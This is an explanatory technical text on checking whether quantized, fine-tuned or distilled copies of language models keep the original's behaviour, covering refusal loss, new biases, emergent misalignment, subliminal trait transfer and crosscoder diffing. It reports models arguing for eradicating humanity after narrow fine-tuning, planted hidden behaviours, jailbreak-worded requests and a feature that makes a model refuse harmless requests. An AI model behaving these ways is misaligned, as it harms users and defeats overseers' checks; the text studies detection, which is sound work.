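Reusing interpretability tools across models may not require the models to be interchangeable. Chen and colleagues mapped the larger Pythia's activations into the smaller model's space and applied probes trained on the smaller one. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. The researchers also transferred steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case to make Gemma answer in another language. With the same stitch, the vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular tool will transfer.

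### What success and failure establish

A successful task-trained stitch shows that some map of the permitted kind gives the receiver enough information to do the task on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the two original networks respond to the same things in the input. It also doesn't show that the stitched network gives the same answers as the receiver, because the usual test compares only their accuracies. Counting the answers that flip between the receiver and the stitched network would address this second problem.

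A failure can mean that no suitable map exists or that training didn't find one. Csiszárik and colleagues point out that the measured accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best stitch could reach. In their experiments, training from a random start sometimes produced a poor stitch, and starting from the directly matched stitch was consistently better. For the two-layer stitch from layer 2 of DINOv2 into SigLIP2, ordinary task training reached only 25.1%, which greatly overstated the mismatch. Mai and colleagues reached 51.7% by training the stitch first to match the receiver's final activations and then on the task.

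A tester can guard against this by using the same training procedure to stitch the receiver to itself and to a copy trained from another seed. If those stitches succeed and the stitch from the sender fails, the failure is good evidence that the two representations are incompatible under the permitted maps. Balogh and Jelasity reject task-trained stitching as a measure of similarity, but they accept it as evidence of dissimilarity because a stitch trained on the task can succeed in so many ways. A stitch may also fail because the sender is less accurate. The stylised network classified only 56% of its own images correctly, so its failure to stitch into the ImageNet network may add little to what its accuracy already showed.

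With a quantized copy of a model, the tester should first try leaving out the stitch. Quantization doesn't reorder or mix the neurons, so the copy's early layers should work directly with the original's late layers. A trained stitch might repair some of the rounding damage that the tester is trying to detect.

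## Testing refusals, biases and values directly

Someone who needs to know whether a copy still refuses dangerous requests can send it some and compare its replies with the original's. This takes more work than rerunning a benchmark, because there is no answer key and a person or another model has to judge each reply. To avoid that work, people may be tempted to test safety only if general quality has dropped.

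### Stable quality and fewer refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Some copies were quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, and others used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. The main measure of quality was BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations to score how closely a text resembles a reference answer.

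Kadadekar calls a copy a hidden-danger case if its quality falls by at most 2 percentage points while its refusal rate falls by at least 10. The case is near-hidden if quality falls by between 2 and 5 points. Copies that lose both quality and refusals are less of a concern, because a quality check would catch them. The table lists all ten cases, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Quantization | BERTScore | Refusal rate |
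|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (near-hidden) | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

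Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies are hidden-danger cases. No GGUF copy is, at the common 4-bit setting (Q4_K_M) or anything milder.

The refusal rates in the table can't come from the study's main judge, a language model. The largest changes based on that judge's labels were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, both smaller than the largest falls in the table. For 3-bit GGUF, the largest change was 8.2 points, which would miss the 10-point threshold. Kadadekar reports that using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten classifications, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.2-point change. The biggest falls exceed the threshold either way, but the cases near it are less certain.

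BERTScore was probably also a poor measure of ability here, since a 4-bit copy of a small model is unlikely to be 8 points better than the original. The table is good evidence that a copy shouldn't be approved just because its text still resembles the reference answers, but it doesn't show directly that accuracy held up.

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) measured how accuracy changed when they applied GPTQ to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, fell from 29.7% to 29.2% (a relative loss of 1.7%). Its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% (a relative loss of 17.8%). MedMCQA is a weak check on what the model kept, since guessing among four options would score 25%. But accuracy also changed little on MedQA, a set of US licensing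 questions, falling from 59.6% to 58.9%.

The fall in refusals is 30 out of 450 requests, or about two standard errors if we treat the two sets of replies as independent samples. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Twagirayezu and Mitra highlight this model as the worst of five, scored refusals with a keyword-based classifier and ran no paired test. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B refused slightly more often than its original, and 8-bit copies changed little.

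### New biases in individual answers

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested for bias with 12,148 questions from the BBQ benchmark. Each question describes a situation involving people from different social groups and asks something the description doesn't settle, so the right answer is always "unknown". The researchers asked every question five times, with some randomness in the sampling. They then counted the questions on which the full-precision model never chose the stereotyped answer but the compressed copy chose it at least once. The last two columns show the rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

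| | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | +4.0% | +27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | +10.5% | +83.3% |

These counts include only changes for the worse, and some of those changes would have appeared if the original model had been asked five more times. The 8-bit copies are almost the same as the originals, so their column gives a rough idea of how many, and it suggests that most of the change at 4 bits is real. At 3 bits, Phi's perplexity had nearly doubled, so its new stereotyped answers may just be part of a general collapse. Mistral's result is harder to explain that way, because it had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits of the three models and the most newly biased answers.

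Some answers also improved. On questions where the original almost always chose the stereotype, the 3-bit copies chose it about 71% of the time. But averaged over all questions and models, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% at 3 bits, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

Changes in refusals can cancel out in the same way. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examines a different kind of compression, which lowers the precision of the intermediate results a model stores while reading and writing text. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests fell from 35.6% to 33.4%, a net loss of seven refusals. But the model stopped refusing 23 requests and started refusing 16 others. Gemma 2 9B lost almost none of its refusals at the same precision.

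### When quantization leaves safety alone

Mild quantization often has little effect on overall refusal rates. Among Kadadekar's GGUF copies at Q4_K_M or milder, the refusal rate measured by the judge never changed by more than 2.7 points. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) cites a study by Prasad and Pal, which found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on most models and that sampling temperature mattered more. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

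Studies can disagree even about a single model. Kadadekar found that an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 22.7 points less often than the original. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) made an AWQ copy of the same model and found no significant change. An ordinary 4-bit copy in Kaya's study complied with fewer harmful requests than the original. The two studies used different software, requests and judges, any of which could explain the difference.

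Kaya mainly asked why the direction of change varies. Any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might shift a given model's behavior in the same direction, or the direction might depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. Kaya compared three chat models with their 4-bit copies in two settings. In one, the reply already had a compliant opening, which tests how robust a model's refusals are. In the other, the models received harmful requests worded to get around their safeguards and generated the whole reply.

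In the first setting, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. In the second, Llama 3.2 3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Each of these models changed in only one setting, and the third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't change significantly in either. Kaya then repeated the two affected comparisons with artificial errors in place of the rounding error E, which is the rounded weights minus the original weights W. Kaya shuffled E within small groups of weights, replaced it with random noise of the same size, or reversed its sign to give W − E. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

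| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Real error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The direction of change therefore seems to depend mostly on the specific rounding error. However, neither sign-reversed result is significant on its own, and the three shuffled errors moved Llama by an average of −4.8 points, almost half the real effect. Still, the finding makes it unsurprising that two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently.

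Kaya also added only half the rounding error to Llama. The model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with the harmful requests fell by 5.8 percentage points. A check on text prediction would probably have missed this change.

Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that resembled suspicious ones. The change was therefore not an improvement, since the copy had become more reluctant to answer without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

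### A refusal direction that stays in place

An internal measurement would take less work than judging thousands of replies, and refusal seems like a good candidate for one. Arditi and co-workers found that a single direction in a chat model's activations mediates refusal. A tester could compute this direction in the original and the copy and check whether the two agree.

Kadadekar did this for the AWQ and GPTQ copies. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical, was above 0.97 in every copy, including those whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 points. The angle between the directions was therefore less than about 14 degrees.

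A cosine compares only where two directions point. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's activations reach 5 along the refusal direction, and a typical harmful request reaches 6. If quantization lowers that to 4.5 without changing the direction, the cosine is still 1, but the model now complies. Quantization could also make the later layers require a higher value before refusing.

Kaya measured how far the activations moved along the refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit copy's activations moved away from refusal, as expected. But activations moved nearly as far in several copies whose behaviour hadn't changed, and the 4-bit copy's moved even further in the setting where its behaviour hadn't changed. Across 15 altered versions of the model, the movement did not correlate significantly with compliance. In Llama the correlation was significant but modest (−0.54), and the activations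 of the version whose behaviour changed most moved in the opposite direction to the one expected.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer who fine-tunes a model wants to change only the target behaviour, but the change sometimes spreads well beyond it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment by Betley and co-workers that started this line of research. After fine-tuning on only insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for eradicating humanity. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and other researchers have since produced it with incorrect advice in many fields and with training data in which each example looks harmless.

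Terrible advice from a fine-tuned model doesn't establish that a capability benchmark would have missed the change, because the model might have become worse at everything, which a benchmark would detect. Domingues and colleagues point out that the usual test, in which a judge model rates answers to a small set of open questions (sometimes fewer than ten), can't reliably distinguish such a general decline from a change in conduct. To show that conduct changed while benchmark scores still matched, a study has to measure both in the same model.

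Their own benchmark, EMERGE, records capability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It compares each model with itself before fine-tuning on up to 3,202 items, and has two further safeguards:

- It leaves out items on the subject of the training data. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives more bad medical advice, that is ordinary learning.
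- For 12 of the 13 training sets, it includes a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers.

The controls showed almost no emergent misalignment, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning on those prompts can explain the effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

They also found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. They cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things. An overall misalignment rate therefore has the same weakness as an accuracy score, and two models with the same rate may need different safeguards.

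Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly restores good behaviour, but they found that most of this apparent recovery vanished once they controlled for response length. A fine-tuned model that passes a test after such training may have learned little more than a different style.

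It isn't clear why the effects of narrow training spread to unrelated prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in partly the same directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. We would expect this overlap if the training changed something the model uses for both, but it doesn't prove that the shared shift causes the bad answers.

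### Traits passed on through distillation

The distilled bird classifiers described earlier kept their accuracy and lost information about the birds' attributes. A student model can also acquire something that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and co-workers demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

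1. Tell the teacher model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats far more often after training, although its training data never mentioned them. Cloud and co-workers did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. The effect may still occur when a developer trains a new version of a model on an older version's outputs, since the two often share a base model.

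Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method that takes little compute. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and adds a trained correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. The width of those matrices, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. Transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and weak or absent at very low and very high ones. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

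The measured effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training at rank 32, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%, so that test alone would have missed nearly all of the effect.

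The case against a general effect is strong for the open models that Nief and colleagues tested. It is much weaker for OpenAI's models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and those are the models in which Cloud and co-workers found the most consistent transmission. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transmission in eight new kinds of training task, but all the experiments used LoRA, so they don't settle whether the effect is general. Since many developers use LoRA, an effect confined to it would still matter in practice.

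Testing only for the teacher's known traits may not be enough. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's. Similarly, Nief and colleagues noticed models trained towards wolves naming the wolverine as their favourite animal.

### Changes that come from the scoring

Some apparent changes in safety come from the method of scoring. Let π be a model's true refusal rate, s the share of its refusals that a detector recognises, and c the share of other replies that the detector correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is then

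m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

If the detector's sensitivity s and specificity c are the same for the original and the copy, the measured change is the true change multiplied by s + c − 1. An imperfect detector then makes a change look smaller, but can't create one. If compression changes s or c, however, the measured rate can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose both models refuse 60% of requests, and the detector never mistakes another reply for a refusal. If it recognises 90% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the copy's, because the copy words them differently, the measured rate falls from 54% to 48%.

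Kadadekar found that copies which lost more refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, so a list of stock phrases may miss some of them.

Abbas and colleagues measured the problem in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their first detector looked for stock phrases near the start of a reply. It found only a third of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample, partly because one family of models used curly apostrophes and the detector's list had straight ones. The corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. After adjusting with the human labels, they estimated that refusals fell by 3.6 points and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6. The detector had the direction right, but equating lost refusals with harmful replies would have overstated the harm considerably.

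That estimate rests on only 100 labelled replies, and the two annotators agreed only moderately before discussing them. It also assumes that, among replies the automatic methods classified the same way, people would find the same share harmful at both precisions. The sample was too small to test this assumption.

Multiple-choice tests of truthfulness can be even less stable. Abbas and colleagues scored one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on a benchmark where it had to prefer a correct answer to a made-up one. The table shows how its accuracy changed after 4-bit quantization under four scoring rules.

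| Scoring rule | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token of each answer | +9.8 |
| Total log-probability of each answer | +0.8 |
| Choice of a letter, answers in the published order | −13.6 |
| Choice of a letter, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

The correct answer always came first in the published order, so a change in a model's preference for the first option would look like a change in truthfulness. Quantization significantly changed that preference in all eight models, though not always in the same direction.

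How requests are batched can also affect whether a model refuses them. With one common 8-bit method, shuffling the order of 520 harmful requests changed the refusal label on 35 of the same model's replies, compared with one at 16 bits. The overall refusal rate was stable because nearly as many replies changed to refusals as changed from them, but a comparison of individual replies would have counted the 35 changes as effects of quantization.

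### A procedure for comparing safety behaviour

These studies suggest a procedure much like the equivalence test for accuracy, with extra checks on the scoring:

1. List the behaviours that matter and declare a margin for each. Include harmless requests that look suspicious, or a copy that refuses everything will pass.
2. Send both models the same requests, with the system prompt and settings they will have in use.
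3. Run the original again under slightly different conditions, or run an 8-bit copy, to see how many labels change anyway.
4. Have two different judges label the replies, and have people label a sample from both models that includes replies on which the judges disagree.
5. Apply the equivalence test to each behaviour separately, with enough requests for its flip rate.
6. Report every model separately.

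Abbas and colleagues set a margin for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It was several times the difference between two runs of the same model and well below the largest loss they had measured. This is a sensible way to set a margin, but a margin for refusals should also reflect how much harm an extra compliant reply could do.

Step 3 matters because many labels are unstable. Kaya's 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of requests in the first setting, but their overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points.

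Kaya's results also show why one judge isn't enough. In the first setting, the 4-bit Llama passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin when a judge model labelled the replies (90% interval −3.0 to +3.0). It failed with human labels, which covered fewer replies (−9.1 to +10.7). For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge model labelled 21% of replies harmful, compared with 38% in the human labels. Much of the disagreement was over replies that the length limit had cut off just as they began to comply. Kaya was the only human annotator, so a second person should check the human labels too.

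Pooling the models would have hidden Qwen's change, since the combined result in that setting wasn't significant. Abbas and colleagues found a more extreme case. In their tests of eight models, 4-bit quantization raised the average refusal rate on harmless requests from 18.6% to 19.1%, but one small Qwen model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2.

Testing several behaviours makes it harder for a good copy to pass. If a copy truly matches on eight behaviours, and each independent test has an 80% chance of confirming the match, the copy has only a 17% chance of passing all eight. The remedy is to use more requests per behaviour, not wider margins.

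As with accuracy, the margins apply only to net changes, so a tester who needs the copy to keep the original model's refusals should also limit the share it may lose. With a 5% limit, the Mistral model whose refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points would have failed, because it lost 20% of its original refusals.

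## Comparing internal features and what they cause

Sending requests to a copy can reveal only the changes in behaviour that someone thought to test for. Comparing the copy's internal features with the original's could also reveal changes nobody suspected. Testers can look for features that one model has and the other lacks. They can also alter a feature that both models seem to have and check whether the change has the same effect in each.

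### How a crosscoder works

A feature, in this kind of work, is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to some concept. A layer usually encodes more features than it has neurons, so single neurons rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse dictionary gets around this by describing each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and co-workers introduced in 2024, is a sparse dictionary that covers two models at once. Training one takes four steps:

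1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations of one layer in each, which gives a pair of vectors, a and b, for every token.
2. Use an encoder to turn each pair into a single list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero.
3. Use two decoders to rebuild both vectors from that one list, as a ≈ Σ fⱼuⱼ and b ≈ Σ fⱼvⱼ (plus a constant for each model). Feature j has its own vector in each model, uⱼ in the first and vⱼ in the second.
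4. Adjust the encoder and decoders until the rebuilt vectors are close to the real ones, while keeping few features active.

To see which model has a feature, the tester computes its relative decoder norm, ‖uⱼ‖/(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖). A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 suggests only the first model has it, and a value near 0 suggests only the second does.

### Features wrongly marked as exclusive

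The original crosscoders limited the number of active features with a penalty proportional to fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖). *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways this penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

Complete shrinkage happens when a penalty on vector length reduces a concept's vector to zero in a model that has the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in a chat model and 0.3 in the base model it came from, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length. The best length v for the base model's vector minimises (0.3 − v)² + 0.8v, which gives zero. The chat model's vector shrinks only to 0.6. The feature therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the same concept.

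The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two exclusive ones. A shared feature with a vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty of f(1 + 1). Two features that are always active together, one exclusive to each model, have a total penalty of f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1), which is the same, so the penalty does not prevent the split.

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder of this kind on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and it marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. To check each feature, they found the multiple of its chat vector that best explained the base model's activations, and divided it by the multiple that best explained the chat model's. This ratio is near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.3. Most of the 3,176 features failed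 a stricter version of the check, which tests for each problem separately.

A different rule, BatchTopK, mostly removed both problems. It doesn't penalize length, and it keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text, so splitting a feature uses up two places instead of one. The remaining chat features included ones for harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings.

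The researchers also tested whether these features affect the output. They added the features' chat vectors to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Over the opening tokens of a reply, adding the half of the features ranked most exclusive removed 50% of the divergence, while adding the other half removed 6%.

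Adding every feature in the dictionary removed 78% of the behavioural difference between the two models over the opening tokens and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did. Finding no features exclusive to one model is therefore weak evidence that two models match.

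Crosscoders can also overestimate how much two models share. A shared feature helps to rebuild both models' activations, so training favours shared features over exclusive ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It concludes that the standard training objective causes this overestimate when the two models' activations differ a lot. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that a variant with several dimensions per feature can even merge two unrelated features, one from each model, into a single "shared" one.

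### Comparing models from different developers

Until recently, researchers had used crosscoders only to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied them to models with different architectures. They countered the bias towards shared features by dividing the dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second, and shared features. A feature reserved for one model is not used to reconstruct the other's activations.

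On artificial data with known features, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive ones than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also produced more false positives. The design fixes the number of exclusive features before training, so it would assign that many even to two identical models. The number therefore doesn't measure how much two models differ.

In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, 5% of the dictionary was reserved for features exclusive to one model, and training used 100 million pairs of activations. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally declined to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it write something like propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A feature exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American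 superiority.

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political differences. In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, they found a GPT-OSS feature they hadn't known to look for, which controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening the feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing but mostly invented the text it was asked to reproduce.

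To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to convert the feature's vector. They steered each model with its own version of the vector, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were. All the features described above got the highest possible score for exclusivity. That score means the converted vector did not reproduce the feature's effect, which could also happen if the map was poor in that direction. The score also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may well have information about the Party's positions without having a single direction that steers its answers towards them.

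Most of the features marked as exclusive did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some real differences were easy to miss. Across five runs with different random seeds and sizes of the exclusive set, the broad Party feature appeared every time and the American feature four times. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method for finding candidates that other tests can check.

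### Finding a small planted change

Their design had trouble with models that differ only by fine-tuning, where the change may be small and affect few inputs. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) modified it for this case in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They added a training objective that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference b − a between the two models' activations, using only the features not reserved as shared. They also included replies from each model, since the effects of fine-tuning should be strongest there.

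The researchers tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours. Some had learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F for cakes. Others had a secret word to hint at, emergent misalignment, or a liking for cats acquired through subliminal learning. The researchers steered each model with the three features most specific to its fine-tuned version. They counted a success if both the effects of steering and the texts that most activated a feature pointed to the planted behaviour.

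By this standard, the method succeeded on all ten models. An earlier design that reserves some features as shared succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five. The result was weakest for the liking for cats, where steering had little consistent effect on general questions and, in the original model, produced enthusiasm for all kinds of animals.

The researchers knew what they had planted, which makes success easier to recognise. They therefore also gave a separate language model the steered replies and the most activating texts and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. This model did about as well as an existing method in which an AI agent questions the fine-tuned model, except on the liking for cats, where it did worse.

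Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they define a false positive as a method finding no working feature for a model, which most people would call a miss. By the usual definition there were many, because in most cases only one of the three selected features had any systematic effect. As a control, they compared a model with itself, and every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This test is easy to pass, since identical models produce identical activations on the same text. A harder control would compare the model with a copy that has many harmless differences, such as one fine-tuned on ordinary text.

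Steering with the recovered features often produced the planted behaviour in the original model too. Strengthening the cake feature, for example, made it endorse the false oven temperature that it had correctly rejected before. The original therefore already had a counterpart to this direction that could affect its answers, and fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses it. Two models can share a feature and still differ in what activates it or in what it does once active.

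### Interchange interventions

To find out what part of a network's activations does, researchers replace it with the corresponding part from a run on another input. This is an interchange intervention, a method that *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied to language models. Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it computes x + y first and then adds z. The test goes like this:

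1. Run the network on an original input, say (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and record the part of the layer that is supposed to hold x + y.
3. Run the original input again, but overwrite that part of the layer with the recorded value, and let the later layers finish.
4. Compare the output with the prediction. If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 4 + 5 from the source to 3 from the original and gives 12.

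Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the output matches the prediction. An algorithm that passes every trial is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that stays correct when someone changes the network's internal steps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that this measure is just ordinary accuracy if the original and source inputs are always the same. Benchmark accuracy is therefore the special case in which the internal steps are left unchanged.

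The table shows three invented networks that add three numbers correctly for every input.

| | Hidden layer | Output | Result for (1, 2, 3) | Result after copying the first neuron from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (x + y, z, x + y) | first + second neuron | 6 | 12 |
| Network B | (x + y, z, x + y) | second + third neuron | 6 | 6 |
| Network C | (x, y + z, 0) | first + second neuron | 6 | 9 |

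A and B have identical activations at this layer for every input, so every similarity measure would give them a perfect score there. But the intervention changes only A's answer, because B never uses its first neuron. A method for controlling A through that neuron would therefore have no effect on B.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested hypotheses at each of its 12 layers. In trained networks, a quantity such as x + y is usually spread over many neurons, so they used distributed alignment search, the method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method freezes the network and trains a rotation of the activations that gathers the quantity into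 a chosen number of dimensions.

The network held the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and by layer 11 it held only their total. Between those layers, the hypothesis that it had computed x + y was more accurate than the hypotheses about other partial sums, but still only partly accurate. The network seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

One hypothesis, that the relevant dimensions determine the final answer, passed perfectly at every layer. But this is almost bound to be true, and it reveals nothing about the steps leading to that answer. Two networks could both pass such a test while working in completely different ways. Pîslar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the accuracy of a more specific hypothesis and how many inputs it explains.

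Changing the input can also distinguish networks that ordinary data can't. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on pictures of three handwritten digits in which high digits were always reddish and low ones greenish. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the label depends on whether that digit is at least 5. After training on 60,000 examples, the classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers recoloured or replaced a single digit, the classifiers were wrong in 26% of cases, because they had learned to use the colour. More data with the same link between colour and value would not have helped.

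### Extending the test to two models

A tester can also run an interchange intervention between two models. The tester first learns an alignment, a map between the part of the first model that holds some quantity and the corresponding part of the second. The tester then runs the source input through the first model, records the value, uses the alignment to translate it, and writes the result into the second model's run on the original input. If the second model's output changes as predicted, and the test also succeeds from the second model to the first, the two parts play the same causal role on those inputs.

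In the example, pairing A's first neuron with B's third makes the two networks match. Copying the value 9 from A into that neuron of B gives 12, the correct output. No alignment can make C match A, because C has the same activations, (1, 5, 0), for the original inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). Copying in 9 therefore gives the same output for both, but the correct outputs are 12 and 11.

Minder and colleagues' experiment with the base and chat models is a test of this general kind. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran a looser test. They used the crosscoder's shared features to transfer a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, and the vector had a very similar effect in both models. Judging the tone of steered text is less exact than predicting a particular output, but it doesn't require a hypothesis about the model's algorithm.

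### Equivalence without knowing the algorithm

For most tasks, nobody can write down the algorithm that a large model uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it. It defines two interpretations (high-level descriptions of how a model does a task) as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. They are approximately equivalent if every network that implements either one is within a chosen distance of a network that implements the other.

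Nobody can list every such network, so they generate a sample. They start from each model's circuit, the part of the network that causes its behaviour on the task, and alter components outside it. The altered versions should still use the same algorithm. The test then goes as follows:

1. Make two variants of the first model and one of the second.
2. Check whether the first model's two variants are at least as close to each other as one of them is to the variant of the second model. The distance measures how badly a linear map fits between their activations.
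3. Repeat with the two models' roles exchanged, and count the number of times the answer is yes (0, 1 or 2).
4. Average the count over many rounds. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |average − 1|.

If the two models use the same algorithm, each check should be like a coin toss, so the average is 1 and the score is 1. If each model's variants are always closer to one another, the average is 2 and the score is 0.

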